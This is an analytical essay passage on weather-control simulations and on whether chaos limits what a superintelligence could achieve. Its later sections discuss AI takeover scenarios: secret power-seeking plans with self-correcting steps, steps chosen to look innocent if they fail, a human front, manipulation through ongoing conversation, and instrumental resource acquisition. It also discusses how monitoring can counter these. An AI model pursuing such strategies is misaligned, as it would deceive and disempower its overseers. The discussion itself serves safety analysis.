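The optimiser could change the temperature at about 300,000 points in Iniki's simulation at once, which no machine can do in the real atmosphere. Hoffman and colleagues suggested that a solar power station in space might heat the air with microwaves, and considered a 6-gigawatt one. But warming the full depth of the atmosphere by 1°C over an area 200 kilometres square takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ joules, or roughly two years of that station's output. They called the energy needed "enormous", though halving the grid spacing more than halved it, and they hoped this trend would continue on much finer grids.

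In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz’s butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) used Lorenz's three equations of 1963. When plotted, the solution traces a path that switches irregularly between two loops that look like a butterfly's wings. Miyoshi and Sun wanted to keep the path on one wing.

One run of the equations served as the real weather. The controller received only noisy observations of it, one set every eight time steps, and made three forecasts from them. If any forecast switched wings, the controller pushed the "real" run slightly at each of the next seven steps, choosing the direction by comparing a forecast that switched with one that did not. Miyoshi and Sun repeated this 40 times for each size of push, with each trial lasting about 107 circuits of a wing. The results below are for forecasts four circuits long.

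| Size of each push | Share of the typical observation error | Trials that stayed on one wing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.4% | 2 of 40 |
| 0.03 | 2.1% | 39 of 40 |
| 0.05 | 3.5% | 39 of 40 |
| 0.1 | 7.1% | 33 of 40 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 21 of 40 |

The successful pushes were much smaller than the typical error of 0.32 in the controller's estimate of the state. This can work because nearby states respond to a push in much the same way, so the direction of the push can be right even when the estimated state is slightly wrong. False alarms did little harm when the pushes were small. Large pushes worked less well and did harm when they were unnecessary.

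The controller still needed forecasts, but feedback reduced their required length from 107 circuits to about four. The controller rarely succeeded when forecasts covered less than about two and a half circuits, because a switch takes about 2.3 circuits to develop.

Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, then used small pushes to prevent extreme values in a larger model, although the controller could observe only part of it. Other researchers used models of real air. *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control* (2024) looked for changes that would produce a chosen rainfall pattern from a single bubble of warm air. Testing every possible push separately took 3,880 short simulations and about four hours. This would be infeasible for a global model with half a billion points, but neural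 networks can estimate the effects of many pushes at once.

In *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (2025), interventions as large as those allowed in the warm-bubble test sometimes violated the model's physics so badly that simulations of realistic weather failed. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) spread its intervention over two days, adjusting the water vapour in the lowest layer of a simulated cyclone.

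*Weather Jiu-Jitsu* (Huang, Liu and Lall, 2026) reports the most ambitious results. It used Aurora, an AI weather model, and looked for places upstream of a storm where the flow was most sensitive. In simulations, changing the air once at two or three such places, seven days before landfall, moved Hurricane Sandy's track by about 322 kilometres. A similar change raised the lowest temperatures of the 2021 Texas freeze by about 10°C. For an atmospheric river, a long band of moist air that can cause floods, the change cut the flow of water vapour by only about 5%.

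These results are weak evidence that anyone could steer a real storm. Aurora is one of the models in which Selz and Craig found no physically consistent butterfly effect, so it leaves out much of the small-scale disturbance that would compete with a push. It was also trained on natural weather, which contains few sudden patches of artificially heated air.

The pushes were also large, changing the local temperature by 6.7 to 10.4°C. They were meant to represent cloud seeding, in which aircraft release particles that make supercooled water freeze. Freezing one gram of water in each kilogram of air warms the air by only about a third of a degree. Seeding could not warm the air by anything close to 7°C unless the new ice also took up a great deal of water vapour.

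Huang and colleagues report that control took less than 2% of the system's energy most of the time in a simple model of the jet stream, and less than 0.03% in Lorenz's 1963 model. But 2% of the energy in the world's winds is about as much as humanity uses in nine days. A more convincing test would use a physical model that simulates storm clouds, include random disturbances that the controller cannot detect, and apply only pushes that existing equipment could deliver.

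### Obstacles to steering real weather

Lorenz's 1963 model has only one direction in which errors grow, and Miyoshi and Sun could control it by pushing a single variable. The atmosphere has many such directions, and a push helps control only the ones it affects. *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method* (2024) therefore examined how to push fewer variables, though still in a simplified model. A hurricane's track may be a more realistic target than the weather as a whole, because the large-scale winds around the storm largely determine its track.

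A push meant to steer a chaotic system must also be stronger than the disturbances nobody can observe. In Valadão and colleagues' simulations, thermal noise alone hid the effect of a tiny disturbance. A butterfly may alter the weather, but countless other things do too, so nobody could use a butterfly to choose what weather follows.

An early push needs less energy than a late one. If small differences in the atmosphere double every 1.5 days, a push made a week before a storm can be about 25 times smaller than one made on the day. Energy rises roughly with the square of a push's size, so the early push needs about 650 times less. But forecasts are less accurate a week ahead, so forecasters may not yet know whether the storm will threaten a city or which way to move it.

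Hoffman and colleagues suggested two ways around this problem. One is to push the weather regularly and correct its course as new observations arrive. The other is to change the large-scale winds around a hurricane several days ahead, because the storm's internal motions change within about a day. They expected small features to be much harder to control, because observing them in detail extends a forecast so little.

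Delay causes a similar problem. A few hours spent collecting data and running a model hardly matter for a large weather system, but a thunderstorm can form and disappear in that time. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) proposes calculating each push one or more cycles ahead in fast systems. This helps, but only partially, because the measurement error has longer to grow. In the logistic map, an error of 0.001 grows to 0.013 in four cycles, which is more than a change of 0.1 in r can correct.

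It is hard to know what an intervention in a chaotic system achieved, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. In August 1969, during the American programme Project Stormfury, the winds of Hurricane Debbie fell by 31% after aircraft seeded it and by 18% after they seeded it again two days later. Researchers eventually found that hurricanes often weaken in this way without seeding.

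Scientists can sometimes trace a local effect. Huang and colleagues cite 2017 experiments that used radar, aircraft and chemical tracers to follow cloud seeding from the release of silver iodide to snow on the ground. Scientists could not trace a change in a hurricane's track a week later in the same way, and comparing the track with a forecast would not reliably reveal the change. In the early 2020s, official five-day forecasts of Atlantic hurricane tracks were typically wrong by about 300 kilometres, close to the 322 kilometres by which the simulated Sandy moved.

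Huang and colleagues propose running large sets of simulations with and without the push to estimate how much difference to expect. Hoffman and colleagues would also check, before anyone intervenes, that the expected effect stands out from the uncertainty in the forecast. Confirming the effect in real storms would take repeated trials. If a push moves storms by about as much as the typical forecast error, a standard statistical test needs around eight storms to detect it reliably, or about 31 if the effect is half as large.

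Successful control would also harm some people. Hoffman and colleagues point out that turning a hurricane away from New Orleans might deprive farmers in the Midwest of rain. Von Neumann expected that an intervention in one temperate region could critically affect another a quarter of the way around the globe, and that the same knowledge would make new forms of climatic warfare possible. Huang and colleagues call for international rules on consent and liability. Such rules would be hard to apply to a single storm, because if a country flooded after its neighbour intervened, neither could easily prove whether the intervention had caused the flood.

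## Whether chaos limits what a superintelligence can do

Some stories about AI give it extraordinary foresight. In one that AI Impacts describes, an AI confined to a box says something that makes its user take a slightly different tone with the next person they meet. This sets off a chain of events too complicated for any human to follow, which ends with tiny factories capable of killing everyone. AI Impacts calls this kind of story ridiculous, because somewhere along the chain the outcome will depend on a chaotic system that no intelligence could predict. (It knows the story only by word of mouth, and adds that few people's views about AI depend on it.)

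The AI in the story follows a fixed plan, in which it acts once and everything afterwards has to happen as foreseen. An AI that wanted the same factories could instead follow a correcting plan, in which it earns some money, hires an engineer, inspects the work and hires someone else if the work is bad.

Suppose that each plan has 20 steps, and that chaos prevents anyone, however intelligent, from making a step more than 90% likely to succeed. The fixed plan works only if all 20 steps succeed, which has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or 12%. The correcting plan can repeat a step that fails, so the same limit on prediction usually just adds a few attempts. The plan takes about 22 attempts on average, and 25 are enough 97% of the time.

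### The argument for a ceiling

Heninger and Johnson wrote their 2023 essay to question the assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unlimited. They allow their imaginary machine any amount of computing power, memory and bandwidth, so whatever it cannot do is also beyond weaker machines. They concentrate on prediction because they would expect such a machine to have an unusually large advantage there. Their reasoning runs as follows:

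1. Many systems that people care about are chaotic, including the weather and probably parts of the human brain.
2. No intelligence can predict the details of a chaotic system beyond a certain time.
3. Planning depends on predicting what each choice would lead to.
4. Skill at anything that depends on those details therefore has a ceiling, which even a superintelligence could not exceed.

The AI Impacts page compares three games. Almost anyone can learn to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so a superintelligence could play it no better than many children do. At chess, the best computers have beaten the best humans since 1997, so people were clearly well below the best possible play. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it comes back, so the limit on skill is low.

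Heninger and Johnson qualify their conclusion by saying that chaos does not make intelligence useless and that many tasks undoubtedly leave ample room to exceed human ability. They also admit that it is hard to prove that a system with many variables is chaotic, and that people can sometimes control chaos or design systems to avoid it.

The claim about prediction is well supported. The claim that so many important systems are chaotic is less certain, since the evidence for chaos in economies and in normal brain activity is weak. Forecasts of those systems may fail partly because people lack data that a superintelligence could collect. The weakest step in the argument is the one from prediction to planning.

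### Long-term goals and Swedish chief executives

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones. They imagine a company with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers, competing against a company run entirely by AI. They expect AI engineers to be extremely useful, because people can test a bridge design or a computer program soon after the AI produces it.

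A company's strategy for the next ten years is harder to test. An AI chief executive might propose a strategy that, like a chess computer's queen sacrifice, makes sense only in light of a vast tree of moves and countermoves. Barak and Edelman think such strategies would be much less useful in the real world than in chess, because the real world is so unpredictable. Beyond the predictability horizon, they argue, a simple rule of thumb does as well as the best forecast, so extra intelligence adds nothing. They conclude that an AI with long-term goals would probably have no decisive advantage over people helped by short-term AI.

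Their evidence comes from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), which compared the test scores of Swedish men in different occupations. The army had tested the men when they were about 18. Their cognitive scores averaged 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 9, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Psychologists also interviewed the men who did reasonably well and gave them a leadership score.

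| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 |

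Barak and Edelman point out that the politicians and chief executives, whose decisions take longest to have their effects, score lower on cognitive tests than the other professionals. They argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

Barak and Edelman's table leaves out the leadership scores, which suggest a simpler explanation. Dal Bó and colleagues think that academics are clever but lack leadership, while mayors and chief executives are slightly less clever but have more leadership, which suits their jobs. Chief executives' cognitive scores also rise with the size of the company. This is a problem for Barak and Edelman, because running a large company involves more people and probably longer plans, so on their account intelligence should matter less there.

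Leaders could have only moderately high intelligence scores even if more intelligence always helped. Suppose that success depends equally on ten unrelated factors, including intelligence, charisma, experience and luck, and that companies choose their executives from the top 1% overall. Those executives would average only 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, almost exactly the same as the heads of large Swedish companies, yet each would still do better with more. Readers made similar points in the comments on Barak and Edelman's essay, and Edelman agreed that the evidence about chief executives might be the essay's weakest part. He added that AI advisers might still supply whatever intelligence a human executive lacked.

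AI Impacts partly agrees with Barak and Edelman, who suggest that doing as well as possible takes less skill when the goal is distant, because simple rules are then the best anyone has. But finding good rules and knowing how to use them can be very difficult. A more distant goal instead reduces the marginal benefit of intelligence, which is the improvement from each further increase. AI Impacts also thinks that a task's time horizon should take account of how chaotic the task is. That seems right, since an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but a pinball player cannot predict the next ten bounces.

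Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different objection under the essay. She argued that a chaotic system eventually loses all trace of its starting state if it stays within fixed bounds. But wealth and technology have long kept growing and are still far from any physical limit, which leaves plenty of room for long-term planning. Barak replied that a simple trend captures the predictable part of such growth and that the rest is noise in the long run. That is a fair answer about forecasting, but a planner wants to change the trend. A company that grows by 10% a year will, after about 25 years, be twice as large as one that started at the same size and grew by 7%, and neither has to predict any particular day's sales to grow at that rate.

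Another commenter described most long-term planning as short-term thinking about long-term questions. The correcting plan is an example. It might take ten years, but someone can check each step within weeks. Barak and Edelman expect AI to be very good at tasks of that kind.

### The pinball dispute

In his pinball essay, Heninger argues that players who cannot predict the ball's path cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. Yet he also describes how professionals score consistently. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim for a ramp that scores a lot of points and returns the ball to the flippers. As far as possible, they keep it out of the parts of the table where it bounces chaotically.

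Critics replied that this refutes the claim about strategy. Catching the ball removes the uncertainty from earlier bounces, so a good player rarely needs to predict much more than the next shot and can keep a game going for a very long time. Players can therefore reach high scores even though nobody can predict more than a few bounces.

A 20-bounce shot in Heninger's simplified game is much like the 20-step plan. Each bounce multiplies an error by at least five. To control the ball's position to within a centimetre after 20 bounces by aiming only the launch, a player would need to be accurate to within 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than a tenth of the width of a proton. If the player could nudge the ball after every bounce, and the factor stayed close to five, each nudge would need to be accurate only to within about two millimetres.

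Heninger could fairly reply that professionals succeed by avoiding the chaos, so his claim about the chaotic part of the table still holds. AI Impacts also grants that a machine could beat people at pinball by reacting faster or by avoiding the most chaotic areas. But then a limit on prediction doesn't limit skill, at least where a player can reach the same goal another way. Someone who needed a high score could also pay a professional to play, or open the machine and change the number on the display.

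Good planners avoid relying on unpredictable details in other settings too. Nobody can know in May whether it will rain on a particular Saturday in July, but a couple planning a wedding for that day can hire a tent. Someone who has bet on that day's weather has no similar remedy. AI Impacts suggests that any intelligent planner has a reason to reduce the chaos around it, since plans are easier to make in a predictable world. It cites the political scientist James C. Scott's observation that planned forests, farms and cities tend to be less complex than unplanned ones. A superintelligence might therefore make parts of the world more predictable, which would raise the highest level of performance possible at some skills.

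### Human success in a chaotic world

People have travelled to the Moon and learned to survive in Antarctica, even though they need predictions to plan and live among chaotic systems that they cannot predict in detail. If chaos severely limited power in general, it would limit theirs too, so an argument that implies they could not have done these things must be flawed.

A defender could reply that people succeeded by exploiting the predictable parts of the world and have little left to exploit. That might be true, but chaos theory gives no reason to believe it, and figures from Barak and Edelman suggest otherwise. They say that the scientific revolution led to a roughly 10,000-fold increase in economic output and a trillion-fold increase in the distances people can measure in space, while human brains stayed much the same. The weather was just as chaotic in 1500 as it is now, so any limit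 that chaos imposed was far above what people had achieved by then. It would be a strange coincidence if people had reached that limit just as they began to build capable AI.

Barak and Edelman interpret the same figures differently. They credit the growth to people's ability to share knowledge and build on it, and think individual intelligence has mattered much less. If they are right, greater intelligence alone might help a machine less than its designers hoped. But an AI that could run many copies of itself, all sharing what they learned, would also be very good at building on knowledge.

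This objection defeats the conclusion that chaos would keep a superintelligence close to the human level overall. It does not refute Heninger and Johnson, who claim only that some abilities have low ceilings.

### Rivals under the same limits

To win a contest, an agent has to do better than its opponents, and chaos limits them too. A small advantage can be decisive if it applies often enough. A casino cannot predict where the roulette ball will land, but on a wheel with a single zero it wins 51.4% of bets on red or black. After 10,000 equal bets, the casino has a more than 99% chance of being ahead.

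A superintelligence that corrects its plan as it goes might notice a failed step sooner than a human would, try several alternatives at once and learn from much more data. One commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay estimated that an AI running Amazon could absorb roughly 30 million times as much information about the company as a human chief executive who spent all day reading reports.

The human executive's AI advisers would have to condense their findings into something a person could read. The AI executive would have an advantage if these summaries left out useful information. If they contained everything that mattered, they might largely determine the decision, and the human would add little.

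Barak doubts that what leaders mainly lack is information. He replied that people choose leaders partly because they trust them, and that an AI might have to be far better than a human to win the same trust. This would be a serious obstacle for an AI that openly sought power. Kosoy pointed out that it would matter less for an AI that worked through a human front, and plenty of people might accept that role in return for money or status.

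Much then depends on the AI systems people have on their side. If those systems are loyal and nearly as capable as their opponent, the balance Barak and Edelman describe could hold. But one commenter warned that AI systems built to defend people might join the other side if they had goals of their own. AI Impacts also thinks people with narrow AI (AI built for particular tasks) are unlikely to be able to compete with a superintelligence. People are bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems.

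A superintelligence that had no advantage in complex long-term plans could also avoid them. Another comment on Barak and Edelman's essay suggests that it would choose short, simple plans that suited its strengths, such as breaking into computer networks. Barak expects AI to help those networks' defenders as well as the attackers. Whether he is right depends on computer security and has little to do with chaos.

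### Predicting and manipulating one person

Heninger and Johnson think chaos might make people harder to manipulate. An AI that could simulate someone accurately could try thousands of sentences on the copy, then say the most effective one to the real person. This method fails if the relevant parts of the brain are chaotic, because the copy soon stops matching the original. AI Impacts adds that chaos would weaken an AI's threat to torture many exact copies of a person who disobeys. The threat relies on victims being unable to tell whether they are the original or a copy, which requires very good copies.

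AI Impacts proposes looking at the most effective brainwashing people have inflicted on one another as a rough guide to how far people can be manipulated. It had not done this when it published the proposal in 2023.

But manipulation doesn't require a simulation. Fraudsters watch how their victims react and change their approach, so a conversation works much like the correcting plan. Barak and Edelman are sceptical here too, and say that people's greater intelligence helps them little when they try to talk a dog out of a bone. A commenter on the essay replied that people are clearly better at this than other dogs are, because they can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more.

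Chaos therefore probably protects a person well against a single message designed to make them do a particular thing next month. It protects them much less against someone who talks to them every day. If that influence depends on constant adjustment, breaking off contact should weaken it.

Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos could make human-level AI harder to build, because an accurate simulation of a brain might have to include proteins or even atoms. But simulating a brain is only one possible way to build such an AI, and developers have since made rapid progress by training neural networks instead.

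### Plans with no second chance

None of these objections makes the story of the AI in the box plausible. The AI's plan depends on a long series of exact predictions, and the AI cannot correct the course of events once it has spoken. More intelligence might make some of the steps more reliable, but not those where the uncertainty comes from chaos.

Some plans that allow for correction along the way are also fragile, because not every failure allows another attempt. Suppose that half of all failures in the 20-step plan end the project, perhaps because someone notices and stops it. Each step then has a 0.90/0.95, or about 95%, chance of eventually succeeding, and the whole plan has a 34% chance. If every failure ends the project, observing the results doesn't help, and the plan's chance of success falls back to 12%.

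A secret attempt to seize power would probably include steps like these, since people who discovered it would resist. An AI could improve its chances by choosing a shorter plan. A plan with five steps instead of 20 would succeed 76% of the time if half of all failures were still fatal. The AI could also choose steps that would look innocent if they failed. People could reduce its chances by monitoring it closely enough to recognise such failures, and by restricting what it can observe, since it cannot correct a failed step without seeing the result.

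## Whether a forecast limit weakens the motive to acquire computing power

An AI that corrects its plans as it goes can achieve a great deal without long forecasts, so it may have less use for the computers that long forecasts require. This matters for safety because an AI that benefits from more computers has a reason to take them from people, even if its goal sounds harmless.

### The claim that almost any goal needs more computing

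The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone deliberately counteracts them. One is a drive to acquire resources. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, he listed the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and said that more of them helps with almost any goal.

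Omohundro's usual example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he says that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) puts the point as a conditional, saying that if having more resources helps the robot play better, it should try to get more. Chaos could weaken the motive only if it meant that more resources would not help, or would barely help, an agent achieve its goal.

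In chess, a forecast limit doesn't weaken a robot's motive to acquire more computing power. The robot knows the position exactly and the rules never change, so searching further ahead gives it better moves. Its opponent may make a move it didn't predict, but it can search again after every move.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals are useful across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples include cognitive enhancement and acquiring resources. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the use of this thesis to argue that AI will seek power.

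Part of Bostrom's case depends on prediction. He defines intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and expects greater intelligence to improve an agent's decisions. But he also lists uses of computing that don't require long-range forecasts. A superintelligence could run faster or for longer, create simulated lives and civilisations, or work out better ways to use the materials it already has.

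### The argument that chaos weakens the motive

Heninger and Johnson argue that some skills have a ceiling. Their case suggests a further argument, which is a reconstruction and not their own conclusion, that an AI that already forecasts about as well as anyone can would have little reason to want more computers. Its premises are that foresight is one of the main uses of computing, that the other uses are small, and that forecasts improve logarithmically with added computing power at first and then stop improving.

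How much of its computing power an AI would use for forecasting depends on its goal. A shipping company needs to know about storms, but a chip designer mostly needs to know how electrons behave in silicon, which doesn't change from day to day.

The claim about returns holds for the length of weather forecasts, but not necessarily for their value. Suppose a city needs six days to evacuate. Extending its hurricane forecasts from three days to four would not allow a full evacuation, but extending them from five and a half to six and a half would. The extra day can save thousands of lives in the second case and almost none in the first. An AI whose forecasts fall just short of such a threshold might therefore have a strong motive to seek another tenfold increase in computing power.

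The claim that other uses of computing power have little value is the hardest to defend. An AI could use extra computers to design medicines, search for faults in software or run more copies of an AI engineer, all without forecasting beyond the predictability horizon. Better predictions would help with some of these tasks, but mostly they would be predictions about things an AI can test and correct. The argument is strong only for an AI whose goal depends mainly on forecasting a chaotic system.

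### Low value and zero value

Even where foresight is the only use of computing, logarithmic returns do not by themselves make demand level off. A simple calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows why. Suppose that each tenfold increase in computing, C, is worth an amount v to an AI, and that each unit of computing costs p. The AI's net gain is

v log₁₀ C − pC,

which is greatest when

C = v/(p ln 10) ≈ 0.43 v/p.

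The total cost, pC, is then 0.43v whatever the price. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the AI buys ten times as much for the same money. Logarithmic returns therefore limit how much the AI spends, but they don't limit how much computing it buys as the price falls.

An upper limit on the value of forecasts weakens the motive further. Suppose that each tenfold increase in computing halves the gap between the value of the AI's forecasts and that limit. If the price of computing falls by 90%, the AI buys about 5.9 times as much and spends 41% less. It still wants more computers as they get cheaper, but it would give up less of other things to get them.

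Bostrom points out that, in standard models of decision-making, information has no value if it will never change a decision. Running a daily weather forecast past its horizon produces such information, at least for anyone who already has good statistics of past weather. More computing power then has no value for that forecast, but the same computers could do other work.

When resources are easy enough to acquire, even a tiny benefit can justify getting more. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that can build self-copying spacecraft, so one successful launch eventually brings in the resources of many solar systems. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use distant resources to defend that planet and calculate better ways of running it. He thinks this could continue indefinitely "even if it were subject to steeply declining returns". His argument depends on resources being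 this easy to acquire, and he accepts that agents without such technology, or with equally powerful rivals, may not find expansion worthwhile.

An AI can have a use for more resources even after it seems to have completed its goal. In Bostrom's example, an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could, after making them, use extra resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32. If checking doesn't interfere with any other goal, the AI never has a reason to stop.

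A small penalty for each check changes this. Suppose the AI values success at a million units and initially thinks there is a 1% chance that it has miscounted, and each check cuts that chance to a tenth of its previous level. The first check is worth 9,000 units, the fourth 9 units and the fifth only 0.9. If the penalty is one unit per check, the AI stops after four. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible never reaches such a stopping point, because each additional paperclip is worth as much as the last. Chaos makes little difference in either case, since counting paperclips requires no forecast.

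*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, suggests that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil would make long-term investment in infrastructure or intelligence less attractive. A forecast limit differs from a short time horizon, which is a lack of concern for the distant future. An AI that can't predict the next century may still care about it very much, and so have a reason to prepare for it.

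### When short forecasts are enough

A limit on long-range forecasts matters less if those forecasts were never worth much. In *Prediction*, the economists Millner and Heyen (2021) built a model to find out when that is the case. Someone who can change course later may not need long-range forecasts, because they can use short-range ones as the distant future gets closer. Millner and Heyen noticed that people nonetheless often treat uncertainty about the distant future as proof that they need better long-range forecasts.

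Millner and Heyen use the example of a firm that must decide how much to produce without knowing future prices. In each period, the ideal level of production is θ. The firm chooses a level X and loses ½(X − θ)² for missing the ideal. It also pays ½α(change in X)² to change production, where α measures how costly changes are. Because the change is squared, increasing production by ten units at once costs ten times as much as adding one unit in each of ten periods. They explain that a firm can handle a small change with overtime, but a large one means hiring people, buying machines and finding suppliers.

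This assumption favours long-range forecasts, since early warning lets the firm change gradually. The firm receives new forecasts for every future period at the end of each period, and the modeller can set their accuracy separately for each lead time. In the 2018 draft of *Prediction*, the best choice is a weighted average of the old production level and the expected ideal levels:

new X = a × old X + b₀μ₀ + b₁μ₁ + b₂μ₂ + …,

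where μₜ is the ideal level that the firm expects t periods from now. The weights are

bₜ = (a/α)(aβ)ᵗ.

Here β is how much the firm values the next period relative to the present one, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the cost of changing production.

Take β = 0.95 and α = 3, which Millner and Heyen consider a fairly large adjustment cost. Then a is 0.58, and the weights are as follows:

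| What the firm considers | Weight in its decision |
|---|---|
| Its old production level | 58% |
| Ideal level this period | 19% |
| Ideal level next period | 10.5% |
| Ideal level two periods ahead | 5.7% |
| Ideal level ten periods ahead | 0.05% |

The value of a long-range forecast depends on more than these weights, because the firm can also use what it learns today in later decisions. Millner and Heyen therefore compared the value of forecasts at different lead times, beginning with forecasts so weak that they hardly change the firm's beliefs. Among these weak forecasts, long-range ones can be worth more than short-range ones because they give earlier warning and cover the periods the firm knows least about.

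The result changes when forecasts are accurate enough to replace one another. Millner and Heyen gave the firm a fixed total amount of precision (the inverse of the error variance) to divide among all lead times. The firm put most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little into forecasts more than ten periods ahead, even when changing production was very expensive. Good short-range forecasts let the firm correct earlier mistakes in time, so long-range ones add little. The 2018 draft describes short-range predictability as "often" more important, while the published version says only that it can be.

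If these results apply to an AI, chaos may prevent forecasts that the AI would have valued little. But this depends on how long the model's periods are, and the model does not fix their length. If forecasts and decisions are made daily, one to four periods ahead is well within the two-week limit for weather, but if they are made monthly, even one period ahead is beyond it, and chaos would prevent the forecasts that the AI would value most.

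The model also assumes that no decision is final. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) gives the exception of a farmer, who cannot switch crops two months after planting. Millner advises planners to "keep conscious of the fact that you can always adjust", which is good advice only when they can adjust. The model also leaves out mistakes that destroy the firm, because it assumes the firm can recover from any miss.

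Three other assumptions of the model matter for a superintelligence. The first is that what the firm learns about one period doesn't help it predict the next, although in reality conditions in one period are usually related to those in the next. The second is that a forecast error of a given size is equally harmful in every situation. The third is that the firm cannot influence its environment, so Millner and Heyen think the model suits individuals and firms better than very large organisations. They would apply it to a town adapting to climate change, but not to the world deciding how much carbon dioxide to emit. A powerful AI might be more like the world in this respect, because its actions would affect the conditions it faced later.

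### Buying something other than computers

Millner and Heyen point out that long-range forecasts often need new science, while better observations alone can substantially improve short-range ones. An AI that accepts this might spend additional money on measuring instruments.

Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", an agent should divide its resources so that a little more spent on any part of itself would bring the same benefit. If another million dollars spent on sensors would help an AI three times as much as a million spent on computers, the AI should buy sensors until the two benefits are equal. Omohundro applies the principle to sense organs and memory as well as computation, and elsewhere lists better sensors among the things an AI would want.

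Applied to chaos, the principle suggests that a forecast limit redirects the motive to acquire resources. None of these writers applies it this way, but the conclusion follows fairly directly. When better forecasts would require too many resources, an AI can instead acquire sensors to detect trouble sooner, machinery to respond faster, reserves to survive what it failed to foresee, or control over its surroundings to make them more predictable. These options differ greatly in how much more computing they require.

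Sensors need a lot of computing power, because a computer has to process all their readings. In the weather example with two sources of error, better measurements also made further computing more useful. An AI that spends heavily on sensors may therefore soon want more computers again.

Controlling fast machinery can take little computing power. The data-rate theorem sets a minimum rate at which a controller must receive information, but a simple program may be able to use that information. The neural network that controlled the Swiss tokamak had less than a tenth of a millisecond to calculate each set of coil adjustments. Training such a network takes far more computing than running it, but most of that computing is done before the controller starts work.

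Keeping reserves takes almost no computing. Suppose a town's harvest fails completely in one year out of ten, at random, and good harvests refill its stores. With one year's food in store, the town runs out only if two harvests fail in a row, which has a 1% chance in any given pair of years. With two years' food, it runs out only if three fail in a row, which has a 0.1% chance in any given three years. Each extra year of food costs about the same and cuts the risk to a tenth. In forecasting a chaotic system, by contrast, each extra day of warning can require several times as much computing. The comparison assumes that bad years are independent, however, and a decade-long drought would empty the stores.

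A simpler environment could reduce the need for computing. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. It has less information to process once it stays in one place. An AI that had made its surroundings predictable might similarly need fewer computers.

An AI would need power over its surroundings before it could simplify them, and people are among the least predictable things in them. An AI that relied on reserves and simplification might want fewer chips but more land, energy and materials, and more control over what people do. This could bring it into conflict with people sooner than a desire for computers would. A weaker motive to acquire computing power is therefore poor evidence of a weaker motive to acquire power in general.

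### Why unpredictability might increase demand

Chaos might also strengthen an AI's motive to acquire more computers. An AI that cannot predict which future will occur has to consider many, prepare for several and keep revising its plans, which takes more computation than calculating one future and making one plan. These ideas are familiar from weather forecasting and planning, but the sources discussed here do not combine them into an argument about what an AI would want.

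Estimating probabilities from an ensemble can certainly use a lot of computing. If an event has a true probability p, an estimate from N independent simulations typically misses it by

√(p(1 − p)/N).

For an event with a 10% chance, 900 simulations give a typical error of one percentage point. Reducing that to a tenth of a point takes 90,000. More simulations would always reduce the error further, but the extra accuracy usually stops being valuable at some point. Suppose an evacuation costs $1 million and would prevent $10 million of damage if a storm struck. Evacuating is worthwhile whenever the chance of the storm is above 10%. If 900 simulations put the chance at 30%, another 89,100 will almost certainly leave the decision unchanged. They also cannot correct a fault that all the simulations share.

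The number of possibilities a complete contingency plan must cover grows exponentially with the number of steps. If three things could happen at each step, a plan for 20 steps has to cover 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences of events. An AI that replanned at every step and looked only two steps ahead would consider nine sequences each time, or 180 in all.

Replanning can save an enormous amount of computing if the AI has time to think between steps and can recover from its mistakes. If it has no time to think, as in a sudden attack on its computers, it has to rely on responses prepared in advance. The AI also has to keep replanning for as long as it pursues its goal, so it will need some computing power throughout, even if the amount at any moment is modest.

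More calculation may not be the best response to uncertainty. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* cites the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's advice to use simple rules for complex problems with many unknowns, and complex models for simple, well-defined ones. Another commenter adds Herbert Simon's observation that people usually accept a good enough answer. If the data cannot show which of two elaborate plans is better, a faster computer will not help an AI choose between them.

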